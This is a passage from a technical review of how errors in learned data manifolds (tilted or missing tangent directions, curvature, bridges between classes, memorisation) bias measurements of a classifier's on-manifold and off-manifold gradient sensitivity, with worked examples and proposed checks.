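The gap between 3.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94.8% on Squiggles has several possible causes. Squiggles had an exact decoder, recomputed labels and over a thousand times as many training images. Xiao and colleagues relied on class-conditional generators to preserve the label, and they note that their decoded images can lie far from the originals. Their CIFAR-10 VAE also produced blurred images when they changed its codes slightly, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones regardless of how the codes were changed. They report accuracy on original images but not on unperturbed reconstructions, which would have separated the effect of blurring from that of the latent move.

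Their second experiment used principal components instead of the generator. For each class, they computed the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the class varies along them. They then restricted perturbations of the same length to either the first or the last components. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 12% when the attack used the first 500 components, to 22% with the last 500, and to 5.3% with all 3,072.

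The network was thus more vulnerable in the directions in which images vary most, which seems to contradict the longer tangent perturbations described above. But this test used 500 directions on each side, so it is closer to a comparison per direction, while the tangent-space experiment compared totals over 128 tangent directions and 2,944 normal ones. Neither subspace in this test is a true tangent space, because the same components are used for a whole class, and 500 directions are probably many more than the manifold has.

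For a network adversarially trained with perturbations up to 0.5 in length, accuracy was 58.7% for the first 1,000 components and 66.4% for the last 1,000. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network was again weaker on the first components, although the sentence that reports these figures also labels them the other way round.

### An explanation without a generator

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial vulnerability to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072. It nearly fills the input space, so almost any image is close to the confident region of every other class. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about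 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072.

In tests on 18 networks, more robust ones had lower-dimensional confident sets, although the most robust still had about 250 dimensions. This correlation across networks trained in different ways doesn't prove that the dimension causes the vulnerability. The method needs no generator and no assumption about where the data lie, but it provides no tangent directions, so it can't split a network's sensitivity into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

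## How does an error in the learned manifold bias the split?

Measurements of on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity use the learned manifold's tangent projector in place of the true projector P. If this estimate is a projector, the squared lengths of the two measured parts still add up to ‖g‖². Any amount an error removes from one squared length is therefore added to the other, so the error can't be detected from the total.

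Kumar and colleagues list three approximations. The method uses the generator's surface in place of the data manifold, the reconstruction in place of the input, and the encoder in place of the generator's inverse. These approximations can rotate the estimated tangent directions, produce too many or too few of them, or take them at the wrong point, and each error biases the split differently.

### Directions tilted at random

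Let T² and N² be the true squared lengths of the gradient's tangent and normal parts. Suppose the estimate turns each true tangent direction eᵢ by an angle θ, which gives

cos θ eᵢ + sin θ mᵢ,

where m₁, …, mₖ are perpendicular unit vectors drawn at random from the normal space. If tᵢ is the gradient's component along eᵢ and n is its normal part, the measured component is cos θ tᵢ + sin θ (mᵢ · n). Squaring it gives three terms. The cross term averages to zero, because mᵢ is as likely to point one way as the other. The square of mᵢ · n averages N²/(D − k), because n has D − k directions to spread over. Adding up all k directions gives

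expected measured tangent = cos²θ T² + sin²θ N² k/(D − k),

and the measured normal part is the remainder, T² + N² minus this.

The table applies the formula to two invented gradients with D = 3,072 and k = 144. The first has T² = 0.09 and N² = 0.91, roughly like a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. The second has T² = 1 and N² = 0.01, like a network that is very robust off the manifold.

| Tilt θ | Standard network: measured tangent part (true value 0.09) | Robust network: measured normal part (true value 0.01) |
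|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.089 | 0.040 |
| 30° | 0.079 | 0.26 |
| 45° | 0.067 | 0.51 |
| 60° | 0.056 | 0.76 |

With a 30-degree tilt, the standard network's tangent part keeps 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.0675 of the squared norm and gains 0.25 × 0.91 × 144/2,928 ≈ 0.011 from the normal part. The tangent fraction is the square root of the total, so it only falls from 0.30 to 0.28. For the robust network, a 10-degree tilt moves 3% of the tangent part into the normal part, which raises the normal part's share of the squared norm from its true value of 0.01 to 0.04.

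Random tilt therefore makes off-manifold-robust networks look less robust than they are. The measured normal part can't fall much below sin²θ T², however small the true one is. If a second network had a normal part of 0.001, a tenth of the first one's, its measured value at 10 degrees would be 0.031, only 22% below the first network's. The same limit applies when measuring sensitivity with perturbations of equal length, as Srinivas and colleagues did. With their k = 128 and D = 3,072, a network with no normal sensitivity would seem to respond about 27 times as strongly to tangent perturbations as to normal ones at a tilt of 10 degrees, and only 8 times as strongly at 30 degrees.

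Dividing the formula by ‖g‖² shows where the bias leads:

measured share − k/D = (true share − k/D) × (1 − sin²θ · D/(D − k)).

Randomly tilting the estimated tangent space moves the tangent share towards its chance level, k/D. A share below chance therefore rises, and a share at chance does not change. If the tilt is the same size for all networks and the estimated tangent space is better than a random one, the tilt does not change how the networks rank by tangent share.

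Random tilt would not undermine Srinivas and colleagues' finding that enough regularisation brings the normal response below the tangent response. The two responses are equal when the tangent share is at chance, so random tilt would not change the regularisation strength at which they cross. It would only make the curves look closer together on either side of the crossing.

Moderate random tilt can't be the main reason tangent directions had such a small advantage on photographs. According to the formula, the average tilt would have to be about 69 degrees to reduce the per-direction ratio from the 11 found on MNIST32 to the CIFAR-10 classifier's 1.6, and about 74 degrees to reduce it to FaceNet's 1.5, and tangent spaces that far off would be nearly useless.

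### Tilts that follow the gradient

The cross term averages to zero only if the tilt is unrelated to the gradient. When the two are related, a small tilt can change the result a lot.

A gradient of length 1 in the plane, with a tangent part of length 0.3, makes an angle of about 72.5 degrees with the tangent line and has a tangent share of 0.09. If the estimated line is turned 10 degrees towards the gradient, the share becomes cos²(62.5°) ≈ 0.21. If it is turned 10 degrees the other way, the share becomes cos²(82.5°) ≈ 0.02. The average of these two estimates is 0.115, the value the random-tilt formula gives for k = 1 and D = 2.

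The same limits hold in any number of dimensions. If the true and estimated tangent spaces have equal dimension and every direction in one is within an angle θ of the other, the angle between the gradient and the tangent space changes by at most θ. At θ = 10 degrees, the share in the example could range from 0.02 to 0.21 even with D = 3,072, where a random tilt would give 0.089. For the robust network in the table, the measured normal part could range from zero to 0.074.

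The theorem in *GeoEdit* limits the sine of the largest tilt, so it can be turned into a limit of this kind. But because the theorem allows the estimated space to have fewer directions than the true one, it limits only how far the measured tangent part can rise above the true value, not how far it can fall below it.

Related tilts can also rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose the second network's gradient has a true tangent part of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for the first, but leans to the opposite side of the tangent line. If the learned tangent line is tilted 10 degrees towards the first gradient, the measured fractions are 0.46 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

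Training the classifier on the estimated tangent spaces can create such a relation. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning loss falls as the gradient turns towards the autoencoder's tangent space, whether or not that space is correct, so the measured fraction can rise by more than the true one. Their second measurement, with tangent spaces from StyleGAN, suggests that the rise didn't come only from the autoencoder's errors.

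The learned tangent space can also tilt away from the gradient, for example when a classifier depends on fine texture that the autoencoder loses. If real images vary in that texture, the measured tangent part of the gradient is too small.

### Too few or too many directions

If an estimate contains only r of the k true tangent directions, it assigns the sensitivity along the others to the normal part. When the gradient's tangent part spreads evenly over the k directions, the measured tangent part is T² r/k. If the estimate contains all k directions plus r − k random normal ones, it moves normal sensitivity into the tangent part, which becomes

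T² + N² (r − k)/(D − k).

MNIST shows how large this effect can be, because the published estimates of its dimension differ so much. Stanczuk and colleagues compared four methods on its 784-pixel images:

| Method | Estimate of k | Chance level √(k/D) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 14 | 0.13 |
| Local principal components | 38 | 0.22 |
| Diffusion model | 152 | 0.44 |
| Probabilistic principal components | 706 | 0.95 |

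A tangent fraction of 0.4 would be three times the chance level with the first estimate and below chance with the third.

Subtracting the right chance level doesn't repair the measurement, because the same tangent share can come from a weak or a strong preference for tangent directions. Suppose 152 learned directions give a tangent share of 0.26, or a fraction of 0.51. If the manifold has 152 dimensions, the gradient's squared length per direction is about 1.5 times as large in tangent directions as in normal ones. If the manifold has 14 dimensions and the other 138 directions are random normal ones, the true tangent share is only 0.10, but the ratio per direction is 6.

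Missing manifold directions mainly distort the total on-manifold sensitivity, whereas extra ones distort the average per direction. For example, if the estimate keeps only 14 of a manifold's 152 dimensions, the measured on-manifold share of sensitivity falls from 0.26 to 0.024, but the ratio of on-manifold to off-manifold sensitivity per direction only falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

Extra directions could explain much of the gap between digits and photographs. If only 30 of the 144 directions from the CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Bordt and colleagues belonged to the data manifold and the rest were random normal directions, the measured ratio of 1.6 would correspond to a true ratio of 3.9. The number 30 is only illustrative, but assuming extra directions is much milder than assuming a 69-degree tilt.

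Using a single rank for a whole dataset also creates false differences between classes. For example, the estimated dimension is 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Using 152 for both would add 86 normal directions to the tangent space of every 1, which would raise its measured tangent share by about 0.12 times its true normal share. The classifier would then seem to rely more on realistic changes for 1s than it does.

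Agarwala, Dees and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry and Generalization*, tested whether autoencoders find the right number of directions on their own. They trained 57 fully connected architectures on MNIST, with codes of 2 to 20 numbers and ten random seeds each, and computed the Jacobian of the reconstruction with respect to the input. If the code is longer than the manifold needs, the Jacobian of an autoencoder that projected onto the manifold would have some eigenvalues near 1 and the rest at 0. But very few of the possible nonzero eigenvalues were below 0.1. Even for the digit 1, with a code of 20 numbers, at most two were.

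Agarwala and colleagues conclude that simple autoencoders probably also learn some "noise" directions and so map onto a surface with too many dimensions. This conclusion depends on the low estimates of MNIST's dimension. If the true dimension is above 20, as the diffusion estimates imply, a code of 20 numbers has no spare directions, and we should expect the lack of small eigenvalues.

Eigenvalues near 0 and 1 don't guarantee a correct projector either. An oblique projection, as Agarwala and colleagues define it, has only the eigenvalues 0 and 1, but its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For the parabola, an encoder that returns the first coordinate gives a round-trip Jacobian at (1, 1) with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The transpose of this Jacobian maps the gradient (4, 1) to (6, 0), which is longer than the whole gradient, while the true tangent part has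 length 2.68.

### Tangents from a neighbouring point

The decoder gives the tangent space at the reconstruction, while the classifier's gradient is usually taken at the input x itself. Agarwala and colleagues point out that the tangent spaces at these two points differ, and they compare them in the same pixel coordinates. Parallel transport, which carries one tangent space along the manifold to the other, would be more faithful to the geometry, but it requires the manifold itself, which is unknown.

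The bias depends on the direction of the gap between x and its reconstruction. If the reconstruction is the point on the surface nearest to x, the gap is perpendicular to the surface, and the tangent space at the reconstruction is the natural one to use for x, though the gradient may still differ between the two points. If the reconstruction is instead a distance s along the surface from the nearest point, its tangent space is rotated by up to about s/R radians relative to the one at the nearest point, where R is the radius of curvature.

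On the parabola at (1, 1), the gradient (4, 1) has a tangent share of 0.42. If the encoder returns the code 1.1 instead of 1, the tangent direction becomes (1, 2.2) and the share falls to 0.39. With the code 0.9, it rises to 0.47. If the encoder's errors are random, their effects on the share partly cancel over many inputs and leave a small bias towards chance. If reconstructions are always off in the same direction, for example towards smoother images, the effects don't cancel.

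Bordt and colleagues avoided this error by using the reconstructions as inputs. Srinivas and colleagues measured at the original CIFAR-10 images, so their results can contain all the errors described so far.

### Curvature

The learned manifold can also be flatter than the true one. *MaDeL* (2026) tested generators on a circle with few training points. Those trained with two standard losses placed samples along straight lines between the training points. A third loss used the known geometry to penalise errors in radius more heavily than errors in angle. With the same data, it reduced the share of samples off the circle to almost zero, so the choice of loss was partly responsible for the shortcuts.

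Suppose the learned curve joins 12 evenly spaced training points on a circle with straight lines. Halfway between two points, the line lies 3.4% of the radius inside the circle but is parallel to the true tangent. At the training points, the line is exactly on the circle but tilted by 15 degrees, so the error in direction is largest where the reconstruction error is zero. A gradient that points straight out of the circle has a true tangent share of zero, but its measured share at the training points is 0.067.

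Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that found mostly low curvature in the manifolds of deep generative models. Low curvature limits the errors from moving to a different point along the surface and from taking finite steps in the latent code. But the finding is about the learned manifolds, and a generator that smooths over bends in the true manifold would also have low curvature.

Curvature biases the two diffusion methods in opposite directions. It makes the normal-bundle algorithm count some tangent directions as normal, so the algorithm overestimates the normal part. The denoiser's Jacobian keeps a small fraction of the normal sensitivity at a clean input, proportional to (σ/τ)², where τ is the manifold's reach. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and σ is a tenth of the reach, the inner product of the gradient with its denoised version counts 1% of the normal part as tangent.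 This raises the standard network's tangent part from 0.09 to about 0.10.

### Bridges between classes

If photographs of cats and dogs lie on two separate surfaces, a smooth decoder can't reproduce both exactly. Its codes come from a single connected Gaussian cloud, so its outputs form a single connected surface, which has to cross the gap. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, derived how much this costs. Let L be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two codes, and let d be the distance between two surfaces that each hold half of the data. The probabilities that the generator and the data assign to some set of images must then differ by at least

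Φ(d/2L) − 1/2,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If L equals d, the difference is at least 0.19. If L is ten times d, it is at least 0.02.

A steep decoder therefore misplaces less probability, but training usually limits steepness. Salmona and colleagues note that BigGAN and StyleGAN2 constrain their generators to keep training stable, and that VAE training implicitly limits the decoder's Jacobian. According to *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022), a continuous generator can either cover all the groups in the data but produce some samples off the manifold, or produce only good samples but leave out some groups.

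The bridge adds a tangent direction that leads from one class to the other, and a classifier is sensitive to this direction. The learned tangent space therefore tilts towards the gradient, and the measured tangent part is too large. In the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines, the ideal classifier's gradient is perpendicular to both lines, so its true tangent share is zero. Suppose the learned curve follows the lower line and then climbs to the upper one along a logistic curve. For an input whose reconstruction lies 5% of the way up, the measured share is 0.035 if the curve's steepest slope is 1 and 0.78 if it is 10. A steeper bridge affects fewer inputs but distorts the split much more for each of them.

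Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values doesn't help, because the decoder's output moves fastest on a steep bridge. A separate decoder for each class removes the bridges between classes, but bridges can remain inside a class whose images form separate groups, such as front and side views of a car. The bias is smaller if the classifier gives both groups the same label, because it is probably less sensitive to the direction between them.

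Diffusion models have less difficulty with data that fall into separate groups. In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, these models generated such data correctly while the Lipschitz constant of the score network stayed relatively small. Diffusion models build an image in many steps, which together can stretch distances far more than any single step. But *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the learned score as a smoothed version of the true one. When the network's weights were regularised more strongly, the score became smoother and more samples landed in the gaps between groups.

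Smoothing affects the two score-based projections differently. In the flat example with σ = 0.01, the true score changes at a rate of 10,000 in the normal directions. If the learned score changes at a rate of only 9,000, the denoiser's Jacobian keeps 10% of every normal component. For the standard network, the inner product of the gradient with its denoised version gives a tangent part of 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.91 ≈ 0.18, twice the true value. The squared length of the denoised gradient is less sensitive to this error and gives 0.099. The normal-bundle algorithm would still give the correct split, because shrinking all the normal components by the same factor changes the singular values of the stacked scores but not the normal directions.

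## How far do learned manifolds depart from the data, and how can a measurement be checked?

The size of these biases depends on how far the learned manifold lies from the data and how much it tilts. Nobody can measure either for photographs, so the direct evidence comes from images that researchers generate from a few known settings.

### Learned surfaces compared with known ones

*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) adapts two image collections for this purpose. In its version of dSprites, each 64 × 64 image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, and only the shape's scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position vary, so k = 4 and D = 4,096. The collection includes every combination of 16 values of these four numbers for each shape, 196,608 images in all. COIL-20 contains pictures of 20 real objects, with k = 3 for each. Neighbouring images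 on these grids differ by a small known change, so subtracting them gives the true tangent directions, and further differences give the curvature and the reach.

The usual measure of error is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either surface to the other surface. Koulakis and Seibold computed one half of it, the largest distance from a true image to the fitted surface. This half is large if the model can't reproduce some of the images, but it doesn't detect extra surface, such as a bridge between two classes, because a fitted surface that filled the whole input space would score zero. Both halves measure only position, so a small value doesn't guarantee correct tangent directions.

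They fitted dSprites with small flat pieces and with a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger penalty on its latent codes. With n training images of k-dimensional data, the error of the flat pieces fell roughly as n^(−1/k), as theory predicts for flat fits. The β-VAE's error fell at about the same rate or more slowly. At the n^(−1/k) rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many images for four-dimensional data and about 67 million times as many for k = 26, the lowest estimate for ImageNet. A method that also fitted the curvature could reach n^(−2/k), which would reduce the 67 million to about 8,000. The β-VAE had standard settings and only three runs, so a better-tuned one might do better, but more data alone is unlikely to remove the error for photographs.

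Koulakis and Seibold also passed the images through the β-VAE and measured the surface the images formed at every layer. The curvature rose and the reach fell in deeper layers, which they interpret as the surfaces nearly crossing themselves. Near such a crossing, a small encoding error could move the code to a different part of the surface with an unrelated tangent space. The average distance between classes increased in layers closer to the latent code.

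These reference values are approximate. The curvature and reach estimates changed noticeably when the grid became finer, because a 64 × 64 image can't show arbitrarily small movements. The method also works only up to about four or five dimensions, far fewer than any estimate of the number of dimensions for natural photographs.

### Data in separate pieces

As described earlier, a continuous generator has to connect separate classes. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) found that a GAN's generator changes its output very quickly in the region between two groups. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a filter based on this finding, which discards a sample when the generator's Jacobian has a large Frobenius norm.

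The same norm gives only a weak warning for a single input. In the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines, take the steeper bridge and an input whose reconstruction lies 5% of the way up. The measured tangent share is 0.78 when it should be zero, yet the Jacobian's norm is only 2.1 times its value on the flat part. With the gentler bridge, the share is 0.035 and the norm is 2% larger. A decoder with a hundred latent dimensions would hide such changes, because the norm is taken over all the Jacobian's columns.

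More or better training doesn't remove the bridges. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that a generator can shrink the area between the groups but not eliminate it. In a two-dimensional example, five training runs ended with the same connecting surface. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* cites a result that a GAN's precision, the share of its samples that are realistic, can fall towards zero as the number of groups or the distance between them grows.

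*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proposes using several generators instead of one, like the class-specific decoders described earlier. If the data has no labels, researchers can assign one generator to each cluster. Each generator then learns from fewer images, which increases the risk of memorisation.

### Artifacts that identify a generator

*Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (Song and Itti, 2025) gives evidence that generators' errors are systematic, so they may not partly cancel over many inputs as random errors would. The paper defines an artifact as the difference between a generated image and its projection onto the manifold of real images. The artifacts were consistent enough to identify which of 27 model architectures (including GANs, VAEs, flows and diffusion models) had produced an image, and they did so more accurately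 than earlier methods.

Song and Itti's real-image manifold was also learned. They trained a VAE on real images and estimated each projection as a kind of average of the nearest real images. Each artifact therefore contains the VAE's errors as well as the generator's, and part of it may lie along the manifold. But the VAE's errors affect all generators compared against it, so the differences between their artifacts must come mostly from the generators.

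Artifacts can come from the generative model's design. Song and Itti mention checkerboard patterns that certain upsampling layers leave in generated images. A decoder with such layers could add the same pattern to its derivatives, which would tilt the tangent directions the same way at many inputs. If a classifier responded to that pattern, averaging over inputs would not remove the resulting bias.

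### Dimensions lost through memorisation

Diffusion models fail in another way when they have little training data. Achilli and colleagues found that the estimated dimension falls gradually towards zero as the training set shrinks below about 10,000 images. They estimated it only around the point where every input value is zero, so the dimension at a photograph may differ.

Their theory predicts that the collapse depends on location. A score that fits the training set exactly begins to follow a handful of training images earliest at points far out along the directions in which the data vary most. At a given noise level, the same model can therefore give a complete tangent space at one input and a collapsed one at another. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) links memorisation at each point to how densely the training data cover its surroundings. Conditioning a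 model on a class or a prompt reduces the number of relevant examples and promotes memorisation. Class-specific diffusion models thus avoid mixing the classes but have thinner coverage.

Even standard models trained on full datasets show local collapse. Osada took images that a public CIFAR-10 diffusion model had copied from its training set and compared them with newly generated images of similar visual complexity. A randomly chosen copy had a lower estimated dimension than a randomly chosen new image 99.87% of the time.

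A low estimate can also be correct. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) describes a framework by Ross and colleagues that compares the learned local dimension with the true one. If the learned dimension is lower, the model has overfitted. If both are low, the data vary little there, as with a logo that always looks the same. For photographs the true dimension is unknown, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from the estimate alone.

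Sharp samples don't rule out collapse either. In experiments by Achilli and colleagues, models trained on intermediate amounts of data produced foggy, washed-out pictures. With still less data the pictures became clear again, because they were copies of training images. Models trained on face photographs showed no noticeable fog.

However, the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from recent theory that a diffusion model learns the region where the data lie before it learns how densely they fill that region. The main theorem, from Shen, Hsieh and He's *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), assumes that the data lie exactly on one connected manifold without edges, that its reach has a known lower limit, and that the density is neither zero nor infinite anywhere on it. The score needs to be only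 coarsely accurate at low noise. With N training examples, the last part of the generation process then approximates the projection onto the manifold with an error of about N^(−β/2k), where β measures how smooth the manifold is.

Their experiments fit this order of events. The alignment between the learned score and the direction to the manifold rose quickly in training and levelled off while the model was still copying few images. This suggests stopping training after the geometry has settled and before memorisation begins.

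The rate is less encouraging for photographs. With N = 50,000, k = 26 and β = 2, the factor N^(−β/2k) falls only to 0.66. If the manifold is much smoother, with β = 10, the factor is 0.12. The theorem also bounds only the error in where points land, not the error in the map's derivative, which is the tangent projector. It assumes a single connected manifold, which excludes data whose classes form separate pieces.

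### When learning errors stay on the manifold

Some errors in a generative model are harmless for the split. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025, *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data*) observed that perturbing a diffusion model's score often shifts its samples along the data manifold but rarely off it.

The first result is that if an exact model receives a tiny error at each step, the density at each point changes in proportion to the density already there, so it stays zero where the data have zero density. This holds only in the limit of vanishing errors, so it can't show how large an error a real model tolerates.

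Chandramoorthy and de Clercq's second result explains the effect through the directions in which the final image is most sensitive to small changes during generation. They call these directions Lyapunov vectors, a term from dynamical systems. These vectors are the left singular vectors with the largest singular values of the Jacobian of the map from noise to image. A model is aligned if the first k of them are perpendicular to the data's score at the edge of the data. Since that score points in the normal directions, the most sensitive directions of an aligned model are tangent to the manifold. Errors made early in generation then mainly move the image along the manifold, because later steps shrink the part of the error that points off it.

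The theorem gives sufficient conditions for alignment:

- The model without its errors reproduces the data distribution exactly, and its steps shrink distances overall.
- Near the end of generation, the steps stretch the most sensitive directions by at least a fixed factor on average.
- The velocity field that moves the samples is almost linear along those directions.
- Its tangent part hardly depends on the normal position, and its normal part hardly depends on the tangent position.

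The published statement has two inconsistencies. It requires the derivatives in the last condition to be much greater than zero, while the proof and discussion rely on them being negligible. The definition of the stretching factors also limits them to at most 1, which rules out the growth that the second condition requires. It is safer to read the conditions as a description of the mechanism than as a list to verify.

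Nobody could verify them in an image model, because they involve the worst case over the whole data manifold and over many generation steps. Alignment itself is easier to test. One can take k perpendicular vectors, multiply them by the Jacobian of each generation step, and make them perpendicular again after each step. The MNIST model that Chandramoorthy and de Clercq trained uses 4,000 generation steps, so 20 vectors take 80,000 Jacobian products per image. One then compares the final vectors with the data's score. In two-dimensional examples a formula gives the score, but for photographs it has to come from the same model. For photographs, the test therefore shows only whether the model's sampling process agrees with its own score, and both could be wrong.

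A lemma also shows that alignment survives errors as long as both the errors and their derivatives are small. Training a diffusion model doesn't guarantee that the derivatives are small.

The experiments support the mechanism for diffusion models. On MNIST, a change along the first Lyapunov vector turned a digit into another recognisable digit, while a change along the hundredth produced artifacts. The sensitivities had a small gap near the 20th vector, above the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST and far below the 152 from the normal-bundle method. On CIFAR-10, a constant-size error of up to 1 in the score left the samples' likelihood almost unchanged. This is a mild test, because an error of 1 is small compared with the score's entries, which are around 100 when σ = 0.01.

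On a dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq compared three variants of flow matching, and none was as aligned or as robust as a diffusion model. The most aligned variant was among the most robust, but so was a less aligned one. This is possible because the theorem gives a sufficient condition for robustness, not a necessary one.

A generative model can sample only from the data manifold and still give the wrong split between on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity. For example, a model that has memorised its training set produces samples on the manifold, but its tangent spaces have collapsed to points. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq acknowledge that their results don't explicitly address memorisation.

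### Retraining the generative model

The simplest check on a measurement is to retrain the generative model from different random starting weights and repeat the split. Bordt and colleagues did this ten times on MNIST32 and compared the resulting rankings of the explanation methods.

Comparing two models' tangent spaces is more informative than comparing their final tangent fractions. If the models give rank-k projectors P₁ and P₂ at the same input, the trace of P₁P₂ divided by k is 1 when the spaces coincide and about k/D when they are unrelated. If each model tilts every tangent direction by an angle θ from the truth, independently and at random, this agreement is about cos⁴θ. An agreement of 0.94 then corresponds to a tilt of 10 degrees, and 0.56 to 30 degrees.

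The tangent fractions, by contrast, can agree closely between runs and still be wrong, because random tilt biases them in the same direction in every run. Averaging over runs doesn't remove this bias. For the standard CIFAR-10 classifier from the earlier example, a 30-degree tilt causes a bias of about 0.01. If the tilts at different images are unrelated, the average over 1,000 images would vary between runs by only about 0.0002.

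Retraining also doesn't remove errors that the models share. Models with the same architecture may produce the same artifacts, and in the two-dimensional example the GANs learned the same bridge five times. Changing the architecture as well exposes more of these errors. Training a diffusion model on half of the data is also useful, because a drop in the estimated dimension suggests memorisation.

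### Sweeping the rank

A sweep repeats the split for many values of the rank r, the number of directions kept. The tangent share always rises with r, so the useful quantity is the increase from each added direction. On average, a true tangent direction adds T²/k, and a surplus direction drawn at random from the normal space adds N²/(D − k), where T² and N² are the squared lengths of the gradient's tangent and normal parts.

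For the standard network on MNIST32, ten tangent directions hold 10% of the squared gradient length, so the average share is 0.01 per tangent direction and 0.0009 per remaining direction. A sweep past r = 10 would show a clear bend. For the FaceNet classifier, the ratio between the two shares was only about 1.5, so the bend would be faint. A sweep is most sensitive when the classifier responds much more strongly to tangent directions than to others.

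The sweep shows when a conclusion depends on the cutoff, such as a tangent share that exceeds chance at one rank but not at others, but it can't reveal directions that the decoder never learned. For projections through a denoiser's Jacobian, the corresponding test varies the noise level σ.

### Looking for a spectral gap

Osada checks for a clear boundary between tangent and normal eigenvalues by measuring the transition mass, the share of eigenvalues near the cutoff. This share should be almost zero, with the cutoff between the two groups.

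The transition mass is a share of D, so it is insensitive when k is small. With D = 3,072 and k = 10, all ten tangent eigenvalues could lie at the cutoff and the transition mass would still be only 0.3%. Multiplying it by D and comparing the result with k avoids this problem.

A clear spectral gap can also be in the wrong place. When a model memorises part of the manifold, the lost directions are counted as normal, and the theory of Achilli and colleagues predicts a gap at the reduced dimension. A rotated tangent space has the same eigenvalues as the correct one, so the check doesn't detect the rotation either. Osada considers it an open question whether a converged training loss and realistic samples ensure the right spectrum on complex real data.

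Another test is whether the diagonal entries of the denoiser's Jacobian lie between 0 and 1, as they must for a projector. Entry i is the part of a change in pixel i that the denoiser keeps in that pixel. Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026), in *Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?*, computed the exact diagonal for six diffusion models. They found no negative entries for two models that work directly on pixels, but up to 5.7% of entries were negative for a class-conditional ImageNet model. A negative entry shows that the Jacobian isn't a projector at that input, but a Jacobian can have every diagonal entry between 0 and 1 and still not be a projector.

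### Comparing decoder tangents with score normals

A decoder and a diffusion model estimate the geometry of the data manifold in different ways, so one can check the decoder against the diffusion model. At low noise, the diffusion model's score at a noisy copy of an image is almost entirely normal to the data manifold. If the two models agree, the score's projection onto the decoder's tangent space should be very short.

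The informative check is the fraction of the score's length that falls in the whole k-dimensional tangent space. Checking that each decoder direction is nearly perpendicular to the score isn't enough, because even two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.02. The table gives the fraction for the flat example with D = 3,072, k = 144 and σ = 0.01, using the random-tilt formula from earlier.

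| Decoder's tangent space | Fraction of the score's length inside it |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.002 |
| Tilted at random by 10° | 0.04 |
| Tilted at random by 30° | 0.11 |
| Tilted at random by 60° | 0.19 |
| Unrelated to the data | 0.22 |

The test also detects surplus directions. If only 30 of the 144 decoder directions were tangent and the rest were random normal ones, the fraction would be about 0.2, close to the value for a tilt of 60 degrees. The eigenvalues of UᵀAU separate the two cases, where A is the denoiser's Jacobian and the columns of U are the decoder's perpendicular unit directions. With surplus directions, 30 of the 144 eigenvalues are near 1 and 114 are near 0, while after a uniform tilt of 60 degrees all of them are near 0.25. Computing them takes 144 Jacobian products per image.

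The test doesn't detect tangent directions that the decoder leaves out, because any part of the true tangent space is also perpendicular to the score. It also misses errors that both models share, for example if they learned from the same blurred or cropped images. When the models disagree, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. Under the diffusion model, directions in which the data vary by less than σ count as normal to the manifold, even if the decoder is right to include them.

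An estimate that involves no generative model can help settle such disagreements. *Wasserstein Bounds for Ambient and Latent Smoothing on Data Manifolds* (2026) compares an MNIST autoencoder with local principal components, computed at each training digit from its neighbours of the same class. It measures how strongly the autoencoder responds along those components and how strongly its decoder responds in the remaining latent directions. The study doesn't treat the components as the truth, because the true tangent spaces are unknown. The components are also poor estimates where the neighbours are far away, as is common for photographs.

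### Comparing the input with its reconstruction

A decoder gives tangent directions at the reconstruction, not at the original image, so it helps to compute the split twice, once with the classifier's gradient at the image and once with its gradient at the reconstruction. A large gap between the two results can mean that the classifier responds to details the autoencoder discards, or that the two points are far apart relative to the classifier's curvature. Agreement doesn't validate the tangent space, since both results use the same one.

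For diffusion models, one can also evaluate the score at both points, and a medical example shows how much the choice of point matters. Ribas and Oliveras Tous studied models that predict a patient's follow-up scan from an earlier one. To map where a prediction is unreliable, they repeatedly add noise to a clean scan and measure how much the denoiser's response varies at each location. On a flat manifold, this variation follows the diagonal of the tangent projector.

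Their model needs both scans as input, and the follow-up scan is unknown. Filling the missing half with zeros produced a smooth, plausible map of the lungs, but its correlation with the actual prediction errors was about 0.004. Using the model's own prediction instead, with nothing else changed, raised the correlation to 0.65. The zero-filled input was unlike anything in the training data, and training doesn't constrain a denoiser's output on such inputs.

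Classifier measurements carry the same risk when the input is an adversarial image, a blank baseline or a photograph from a different source. The problem wasn't visible in the lung map, so inspecting tangent directions by eye isn't a sufficient check. Using the reconstruction keeps the geometry within the region the model has learned, but the result then describes the reconstruction, not the original photograph.

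### Repeating the measurement on generated data

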